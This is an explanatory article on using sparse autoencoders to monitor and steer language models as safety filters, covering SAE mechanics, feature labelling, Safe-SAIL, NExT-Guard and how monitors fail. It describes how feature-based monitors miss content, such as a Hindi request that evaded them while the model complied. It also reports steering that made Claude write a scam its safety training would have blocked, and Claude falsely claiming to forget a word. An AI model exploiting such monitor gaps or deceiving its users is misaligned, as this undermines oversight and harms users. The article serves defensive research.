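# Sparse autoencoders for monitoring and steering language models in production

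## How a sparse autoencoder reads a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that engineers attach to a larger one, here a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, to interpret its internal state. At any moment, that state is a long string of unlabeled numbers. The SAE rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large catalogue. Many features match something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in computer code or a scam email. Engineers can read a feature to detect what the model is processing, or change its strength to alter what the model writes next.

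Both abilities could be used in a safety filter that works on the model's computation as well as its text. At least one company has deployed an SAE detector, and major services run simpler detectors that use the same internal numbers. But the evidence for changing features as a live safeguard comes mainly from research on openly released models.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. A stack of layers sits between the input and the output. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the numbers representing each token through simple units called neurons.

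An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. Each layer reads a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. This view of the architecture is associated with Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Engineers can train an SAE on the output of a layer's attention part, the output of its MLP, or the residual stream itself. The residual stream is attractive because it holds the sum of everything that earlier layers have added.

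A language model's activation on a word can reflect only that word and the words before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, one about a bar that closes at four and one about a bar made of metal. If both begin "The bar", the model's activation on "bar" is the same in each, because the words that settle the meaning come later. A detector therefore has to keep reading activations as the text grows.

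### Neurons and superposition

Reading a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An alarm triggered by it would go off for unrelated reasons.

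The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and an SAE's features are estimates of such properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full demonstration of the idea. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can give each feature one of these directions. The drawback is interference, since a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are seldom present together and there is little interference.

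*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two on-off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in one input in ten thousand. A purely linear readout, by contrast, can never account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Recovering the features therefore takes a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative values differently, and an SAE has such a step too.

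Elhage and colleagues also found that a network can learn this kind of packing through training. They gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

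A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron that must help predict the next token when four mutually exclusive features are possible. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model. Not every concept is a single direction, either. Some models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) treats such shapes as a known complication. Superposition is thus a working hypothesis, and a safety filter does not strictly need it to be true as long as the filter's features detect the right things.

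### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. In the notation that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use, with z for the list of feature strengths:

- Encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and z is a list of m numbers, one per feature, where m is much larger than n. Each row of W_enc is a template for one feature. The encoder multiplies the template with the activation number by number, adds up the products and adds a bias from b_enc. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction in activation space. The decoder scales the direction of each active feature by the feature's strength and adds them up to rebuild the activation as x̂. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction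 error. The set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S(z) is either the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty) or the number of nonzero features (an L0 penalty), and λ sets how much error is traded for fewer active features. With an L1 penalty, the SAE could halve every strength and double every decoder column, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

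Three choices of σ are common in the literature. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold, learned separately for each feature, and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, which directly fixes the number of active features. A detector for one feature needs to compute only that feature's row of the encoder if σ is ReLU or JumpReLU, but with TopK, whether the feature is active also depends on the values of all the other features.

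The SAE learns without labels, and its loss has no terms for specific concepts such as bridges or bombs. People or other language models name the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which they are active. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore prefer to describe an SAE as a set of linear detectors whose labels nobody knows yet.

### A worked example

This example uses an activation with three numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), and an invented dictionary of five features. To keep the arithmetic short, each encoder row equals its feature's direction, every encoder bias is −0.1, the decoder bias is zero, and the encoder uses ReLU.

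| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | After bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemistry | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| 2. Cooking | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3. Instructions | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 4. French text | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.20 | −1.30 | 0 |
| 5. Poisons | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.76 | −1.86 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the token seems to belong to instructions about chemistry. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.14, 1.52, 0.90). The reconstruction error is (0.06, 0.08, 0.10). Its squared length is 0.02, compared with 5 for the activation. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.30.

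The error here comes entirely from the bias, which lowered both strengths by 0.1. JumpReLU with no bias and a threshold of 0.1 would give strengths of 2 and 1 and reconstruct the activation perfectly. TopK with k = 1 and no bias would keep the chemistry feature and drop the instructions feature, leaving a squared error of 1, a fifth of the activation's squared length.

An activation that contains only cooking, at strength 1, is x = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The cooking feature correctly activates at 0.9. But the directions for cooking and poisons overlap, with a dot product of 0.36, so the poisons feature also activates, at 0.26 after the bias. A safety engineer would see this interference as a faint poison signal from a recipe. A threshold of 0.4 on the poisons feature would remove that false signal, but it would also hide any real mention of poison that activates the feature below 0.4.

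### From a one-layer model to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary of that work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the dictionary included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, and most such properties could not be seen in any single neuron. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

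In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A detector built on features would miss any information in the unexplained part, which was up to 35% of the variance. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, which suggests that most features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

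The features included ones for insecure code, deception, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can have a feature for deception without deceiving anyone. The warning applies directly to filters based on these features. A deception feature may be active because the model is deceiving someone, or because the user has asked for the plot of a play about deception, such as *Othello*.

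One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. To test whether it influenced the model's behaviour, the researchers set it to ten times its highest recorded value on every token and left the reconstruction error unchanged. Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering means changing activations like this during generation, without changing the model's weights.

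Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours, which is how most people first heard of steering. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended paying the bridge toll. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic produced this behavior without a hidden role-play prompt or extra training.

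The Golden Gate demonstration showed only that a strong enough push along one direction changes the output in a way that fits the feature's label. Mentioning the bridge in every answer also made the answers worse, but nobody measured by how much. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes the work as qualitative. The original experiments also showed that steering could help or harm safety. When Claude falsely agreed to "forget" a word, strengthening a feature for inner conflict made it reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Strengthening the scam-email feature made it write a scam that its safety training would ordinarily have prevented.

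### Studying, monitoring and steering

People who write about SAEs often treat success at one task as evidence of success at another. In offline study, researchers run stored text through a model and examine its features without time pressure. Templeton and colleagues did most of their work this way. A researcher can discard a confusing feature and try the next, and a mistake wastes only an afternoon.

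Live monitoring means scoring real traffic while the model runs. A monitor is any detector that does this, whether it reads inputs, activations or outputs. It doesn't change the model's computation, and users notice nothing unless a rule acts on the score. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents an open-source library for running detectors inside model-serving software, points out that the signal exists while the model is still processing its input. The appeal is that a monitor using this signal can stop a response before harmful tokens appear, whereas a classifier that reads only the output text has to wait for them.

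Live steering changes the model's computation, so any steering error directly affects what the user reads. A feature can be useful for either monitoring or steering but useless for the other. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model, in which case it might be useful for monitoring but not for steering. Golden Gate Claude was a public research demonstration of live steering and had no safety task.

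Activation probes are an older and simpler monitoring tool than SAEs. An activation probe is a small classifier that engineers train on raw activations, using labelled examples. The simplest probe computes one score, w · x + b, which is the same arithmetic as a single row of an SAE's encoder. The probe learns the direction w from labelled examples of what the engineer wants to catch, while an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations in general. An SAE probe combines the two methods by training a small classifier, with labels, on the SAE's feature strengths. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual arrangement for a deployed model, in which the probe reads activations from a middle layer and, when its score exceeds a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate.

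Recall and the false-positive rate describe how well any such monitor works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of unsafe cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either one. Templeton and colleagues showed that when their chosen features were strongly active, the concept was nearly always present. They had more trouble measuring a feature's recall, meaning how reliably it responds when its concept occurs.

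Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a thousand of them are unsafe. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 of the unsafe requests but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% at the same recall would reduce false alarms to 999, roughly one for every unsafe request caught.

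## Choosing a dictionary and the features to trust

Engineers who want to monitor a model with SAE features first need a dictionary that contains features for what they want to detect. They can train an SAE or use a public one, and they have to choose a layer, a number of features and a level of sparsity. The SAE's training loss is a poor guide to these choices, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still lack features for what a safety filter has to catch.

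### Training an SAE or taking a public one

Researchers have already trained SAEs for many open models. Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models, was the first large public suite. Later suites include Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen-Scope, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. He et al. added a suite for three Qwen3 chat models.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a full suite that covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. If each activation has 5,000 numbers at two bytes apiece, the activations for a billion tokens take up 10 terabytes for one site in one layer, and 1.8 petabytes for three sites in each of 60 layers.

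A safety filter may need an SAE for only one layer, which takes far less compute than training SAEs for many layers. An SAE with 20,480 features that reads activations of 2,048 numbers has about 84 million weights. He and colleagues trained their whole suite on 14 GPUs. For a single layer, finding and checking the features may well take more effort than training the SAE.

A public SAE may also be a poor match for the model or text it is used on. Developers usually start from a base model, which only continues text, and train it further into a chat model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used public SAEs on three chat models in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, but two of those SAEs were trained on base-model activations. Gemma Scope 2 includes tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3. He et al. used chat models but fed them educational web text, which presumably contains few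 scams or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). If a model is closed, its developer has to train the SAE, because nobody outside the company can access the activations.

### Layer, size and sparsity

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Alibaba, made these choices with safety in mind. They catalogued 1,758 features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. They trained SAEs at five depths, from the first layer to the last. They compared settings at layer 17, about halfway through, because middle layers tend to represent abstract concepts more clearly. In the prompts they traced, features in early layers responded to single words such as "sell", and features from the middle layers onwards responded to ideas such as human trafficking.

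He and colleagues found another reason to avoid some early layers. They replaced the activations of Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs, predictions worsened slightly in layers 0 and 1, much more in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually less with depth.

To choose a sparsity level, Weng and colleagues needed a measure they could compute before labelling thousands of features. They wrote 10,000 pairs of queries in which one query contains a dangerous concept and the other omits it but keeps the wording as close as possible. An invented example is "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?" They then counted the features that were active on the dangerous query and inactive on the other in more than 25% of pairs. The table gives this count for six SAEs at layer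 17, each with 20,480 features and a TopK activation function, along with the number of safety features later identified by labelling.

| Activations read | Active features per token (k) | Added prediction loss | Features above 25% | Safety features after labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.124 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.069 | 406 | 1,160 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 1.095 | 120 | 505 |
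| MLP output | 500 | 0.048 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.020 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.002 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety features, so a team that chose by reconstruction quality alone would have picked the worst one for a safety filter. Weng and colleagues attribute the missing features to the rarity of dangerous concepts, which occupy a small part of activation space. In their account, as the SAE becomes less sparse, its features spread over the common concepts that fill the rest.

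Nobody has found a correct number of features. Weng et al. set the number at ten times the length of the activation vector and did not vary it. He et al. compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that, on attention outputs, the larger one preserved the model's performance less consistently. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Leask et al. showing that no basic set of features stays the same across dictionary sizes. Dictionary size therefore partly determines which concepts are available to the filter.

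### How features get their names

The usual way to name a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. A dictionary has too many features to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels and people check a sample.

Weng and colleagues first discarded features with no clear link to safety. They then calculated each remaining feature's precision (the share of its activations on the query pairs that fell on the dangerous version) and its recall on the dangerous queries. In an earlier version of the work, which counted 2,059 features, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recommend a high threshold for precision and a low one for recall, since a feature may cover only a small part of a category.

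That is sensible for building a catalogue, but the surviving features can still make poor alarms, because precision on a balanced test set doesn't predict precision in use. For example, a feature that was active on 80 of 1,000 dangerous queries and 4 of their 1,000 harmless twins would have a precision of 95%. At the same rates, in the earlier example of a service with a thousand unsafe requests in a million, it would flag 80 unsafe requests and 3,996 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, since ordinary traffic is probably easier to tell apart from dangerous queries than these closely matched twins are.

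For the features that passed, the researchers ran 200,000 queries through the model, a quarter of them risky, and grouped the results by how active each feature was. A reasoning model then read examples from every activation level and wrote a description of each feature. This is better than reading only the strongest examples, because a live monitor will also receive weak activations.

A language model used each description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. The description's score was the correlation between those predictions and the feature's real activations. Predicting every token was expensive, so each query was split into eight segments, and the model predicted only whether the feature would be active in each one. This cut the cost by about 55%, and the results correlated at 0.8 with the token-by-token scores.

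The scores depended heavily on the labelling model. Descriptions by DeepSeek-R1 had an average correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. Weng and colleagues treat anything above 0.2 as interpretable to people, and 80% of DeepSeek-R1's descriptions exceeded that threshold. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a feature's activity. Human annotators marked up activations for 200 randomly chosen features to check the automatic scores, so the labels in the catalogue are mostly the work of a language model. The labels are good enough for finding candidate features, but they are not evidence that a particular feature will catch a particular kind of request.

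### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a dictionary divides a broad concept among several narrow features. A larger SAE can lower its error by using separate features for parcel scams, romance scams and bank scams, since each matches its own cases more closely than a general scam feature would. The adult-content features in *Safe-SAIL* are similarly narrow, with separate ones for content tags, video platforms, website addresses and slang. If scams divide evenly into three types, a rule that uses only the bank-scam feature can catch at most a third of them, however accurate that feature is.

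Feature absorption is harder to spot, because the dictionary still has a broad feature and its label still looks right. Chanin and colleagues (2025) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. They found a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but was inactive on "short", because a feature specific to "short" encoded that information instead.

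The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents weapons in general and (0, 1) represents one particular nerve agent. Text about weapons in general has the activation (1, 0). Text about the nerve agent is also about weapons, so its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary whose features matched these two directions would represent the nerve-agent text with both features, each at strength 1. The SAE gets a lower loss if its nerve-agent feature points along (1, 1)/√2 instead, because that feature alone, at strength √2, reconstructs the activation perfectly. The L0 penalty falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. The weapons feature must then stay off for the nerve-agent text. An encoder row of (1, −1) achieves this, giving 1 for weapons in general and 0 for the nerve agent.

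A filter that relied on this weapons feature would detect rifles and grenades in testing but miss the nerve agent. Absorption creates gaps where a special case is common enough in the training data to have its own feature, and these may include some of the most dangerous cases.

Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, partly to correct flaws in the first Gemma Scope. The SAE has to rebuild the activation several times, first with a small group of features and then with larger groups that include the first. In the example, if the small group contains only the weapons feature, the squared error for the nerve agent is 2 with that feature off and 1 with it on. Training therefore tends to keep broad features active, which makes absorption less likely, but a filter's designers still have to test for it.

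### Unstable dictionaries, missing concepts and lost information

The random weights an SAE starts training from affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. With 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. SAEs with TopK, the activation function that *Safe-SAIL* uses, depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary should be treated as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model represents.

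A feature that appears under only one seed can still be a good detector, since what counts is whether it is active on the right text. But a team that retrains its SAE may lose the feature on which a rule depends, and the new dictionary may divide the same concept differently. The filter then needs new features and new thresholds even though the language model has not changed. (An update to the model itself raises the same problem in a harder form.)

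Some concepts have no feature in the dictionary. A feature for a rare concept does little to reduce the average reconstruction error, so training may favor a common one instead. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even their dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. Features for a drug precursor or a new type of fraud could also be missing. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by including risky text from their company's routine business traffic in the training data.

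*Safe-SAIL* has an example closer to moderation. The researchers asked the model what each of 20 pornographic websites was for, 50 times per site, and tracked three features that were generally active on such addresses. The model classified OnlyFans as adult content with high confidence, but the three features were barely active. Either the model used features the researchers were not tracking, or its internal link between the site and explicit content was weak. In both cases, a monitor limited to those three features would have missed the site.

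Features can also respond more weakly to the same request in another language. In one case study, an English request involving the sexual exploitation of a child activated three trafficking and exploitation features at layer 17, and the model refused. On a Hindi version, the three activations fell from 0.62 to zero, from 0.47 to 0.18 and from 0.42 to 0.34, and the model complied. This is a single request, but the pattern is bad for a safety filter because the features failed where the model's own safety training also failed, which is where an independent check would have been most valuable.

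The reconstruction error can hide information too. In the *Safe-SAIL* table, the residual-stream SAE adds 1.095 to the prediction loss. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, the probability the model gives the correct next token falls to about a third of its earlier value, on a geometric average. The MLP figures are much lower partly because a poor copy of one MLP output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that converting to computing power is hard to do well.

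A monitor that only reads features does not insert the reconstruction into the model, so users never see this damage, but the monitor still misses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Explained variance, the most common quality measure, may not reveal the problem. He et al. found that allowing more active features barely changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions, so errors that barely affect explained variance can contain information the model needs.

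### What a feature detects and what it causes

Top-activating text shows what a feature responds to, but a label based on that text may not describe what happens when engineers change the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this in their steering-grids study. They object that researchers usually validate a label by steering one feature at one typical strength. In their grid, they vary the strength in both directions and compare steering a single feature with steering several features together and with steering along random directions.

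They steered by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream on every token:

h′ = h + c · w

Here h is the activation, w is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c suppresses it. In Qwen3-1.7B the activations had an average length of about 1,577, so c = 500 adds a vector about a third as long.

One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly contained phrases in which the model denies having thoughts or feelings. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each question at each steering strength c. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Suppressing the feature at c = −1,000 reduced this to 3.1%, as expected from the label. But strengthening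 it also reduced the rate, to 34.4% at c = 500 and to zero at c = 1,000. The model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

Much of that text was poor. At c = 500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing a similar feature at c = −200 left the text almost as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The feature's label gives reason to expect fewer disclaimers, but not the switch to "we".

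Steering several features together caused damage that no single feature had caused. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features, whose directions barely overlapped, at c = −500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes. A strict test found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random pushes that distorted the activations by a similar amount and none of 360 for five other sets of three features. The result was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, where suppressing three features broke 20.8% of outputs on unrelated tasks and suppressing one feature with a push of the same size broke 12.5%. With so few samples, that difference could be due to chance. Some of the combined effect may come from the bigger push.

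The study also found that the standard test for broken steered text can miss a large drop in the variety of words. The test checks for loops, very short outputs and long runs of one character. In some settings it flagged no text as broken, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

These results don't show that most labels are wrong. The evidence for the change of voice comes from two features, one of them clean, and a screen of all 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further convincing case. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to Qwen's text degrading before its style could shift, so they don't estimate how common the effect is. The models were small, and the labels came from the study's own samples, whereas large labelling projects use a broad body of text. Still, the finding fits earlier work they cite by Arad and colleagues, who found that features that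 respond clearly to a concept in the input seldom produce it in the output, so steering needs its own method of selecting features.

### Are the model's own neurons good enough?

The defects described so far are all in trained dictionaries. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may be able to do without a trained dictionary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the older view that single neurons are mostly unreadable, but he now thinks the field misread its best-known evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and he now attributes this to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

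Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. When neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings, he thinks it is mostly because they began with one meaning and spread to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

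*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published the next month, reported experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a language model judged with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. A safety filter has a harder task because it has to distinguish a request for poison from a question about poison control. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

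The essay quickly drew objections. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models is currently understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models. With added loss limited to 2.9% for every model, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post measures only how many neurons matter, not whether 90% of them each have a single function.

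Those numbers give an initial reason to use SAEs. Templeton and colleagues needed fewer than 300 active features per token, but they reconstructed only about two-thirds of the variance in a single layer, so the two counts are not directly comparable. A person reviewing a flagged message can look through a few dozen features, but not tens of thousands of neurons.

The stronger argument for SAEs is that they can read the residual stream, which has no neurons, since those are inside the MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and interference everywhere would add too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata's main claim about neurons and the case for residual-stream SAEs can both hold. But Linsefors doubts that superposition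 is a very useful concept in practice, so her view only partly supports using SAEs.

Neurons have practical advantages for a filter because they need no extra training, have no reconstruction error, and stay the same as long as the model does. But their labels can be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that contributes the name "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

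*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, on safety tasks, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons require no dictionary training, so they are a convenient baseline, and a team whose SAE does not outperform them has little reason to maintain it.

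### Checks before a safety rule depends on a feature

The dispute over foundations leaves the engineer's task much the same. Whatever the unit, its label is a guess until somebody has tested it on the job in question. These checks follow from the failures above:

1. Test the feature at every level of activity. Use closely matched harmful and harmless pairs to see whether it responds to the concept or only to the vocabulary, and use ordinary traffic to estimate false alarms.
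2. Measure recall separately for each subtype and language that the rule is meant to cover. A perfect score on a small test proves little: with no misses in n independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cases.
3. For every miss, list the features that were active. If a narrower feature has taken over, add it to the rule and search for others like it.
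4. Train a second SAE with a different seed and look for a feature that is active on the same text. If none appears, the original may still work, but the team should keep that exact SAE and expect to redo the selection if it ever retrains.
5. Train an activation probe on the same labelled examples. If the probe catches cases that the features miss, the missing information is in the activations and the dictionary has lost or scattered it.
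6. If the rule will steer, vary the strength in both directions, try all the intended features together, and include unrelated tasks and random directions of the same size. Measure the variety of the text as well as looking for loops, and have people read some of it.

A feature that passes the first five checks and fails the last can still be used for monitoring, but it should not be used for steering.

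## Turning features into a detector

A feature that passes these checks still gives only one number per token, but a live filter needs a decision about a whole message. To build the filter, a team collects safe and unsafe examples, reduces each feature's strengths to one value per example, ranks the features, combines the best ones into a score and sets the threshold at which the filter acts. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple method for each step, so it is the main example here. The paper came out in March 2026 and was later a poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

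### Which model the detector reads

NExT-Guard reads the activations of a guardrail model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, rather than those of the model that generates the answer. The main experiments used Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which normally classifies a prompt or response once it is complete. NExT-Guard reads its activations token by token, so it can interrupt a response partway through.

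This arrangement needs only the text of the conversation, so it could protect a closed model whose activations can't be accessed. But the second model has to run the whole time, and the detector misses anything the answering model represents internally but does not write down.

Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, meaning it needs no labels for individual tokens and no further training of the guardrail. But the guardrail's developers had already trained it to recognise unsafe text, so its features probably depend partly on their labels. It is also unclear how much SAE training the method needs. In the abstract, the researchers describe using public SAEs made for the guardrail's base model, but in the experimental setup they report training an SAE on the guardrail itself.

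### Collecting examples and pooling strengths

The calibration set is a random selection of safe and unsafe conversations from public safety datasets, with one label per conversation. Fang and colleagues format the conversations as plain text, without the special tokens that chat models use to mark turns. SAEs are usually trained on ordinary text, and those tokens tend to produce abnormally large activations.

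Developers can train a detector on stored conversations and run it on live ones because a token's activation depends only on the text so far, whether the model is reading or writing it. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) tested this in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* with detectors that assign a business topic, such as healthcare or customer service, to every token. They trained the detectors on conversations written by another model, then ran them on responses from two small Gemma 3 models. With well-chosen features, the detectors assigned 90–98% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about.

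The labels apply to whole conversations, but feature strengths are measured on single tokens, so each feature's strengths have to be combined into one value per conversation. NExT-Guard does this with max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest strength on any token. Harmful content is often just a short phrase, and averaging would make it hard to detect. For example, a feature that reaches 5 on one token and stays at zero on 499 others has an average of 0.01.

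Max-pooling is sensitive to text length because a longer text gives every feature more chances to reach a high value. If the safe examples are mostly short refusals and the unsafe ones are long, compliant answers, features unrelated to harm will look useful. A team can guard against this by matching the lengths of its safe and unsafe examples.

### Ranking the features

For each feature j, NExT-Guard computes a standardised mean difference from the pooled strengths:

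s_j = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe)

A feature scores well if it is consistently stronger on unsafe examples. These three features are invented:

| Feature | Unsafe mean (SD) | Safe mean (SD) | s |
|---|---|---|---|
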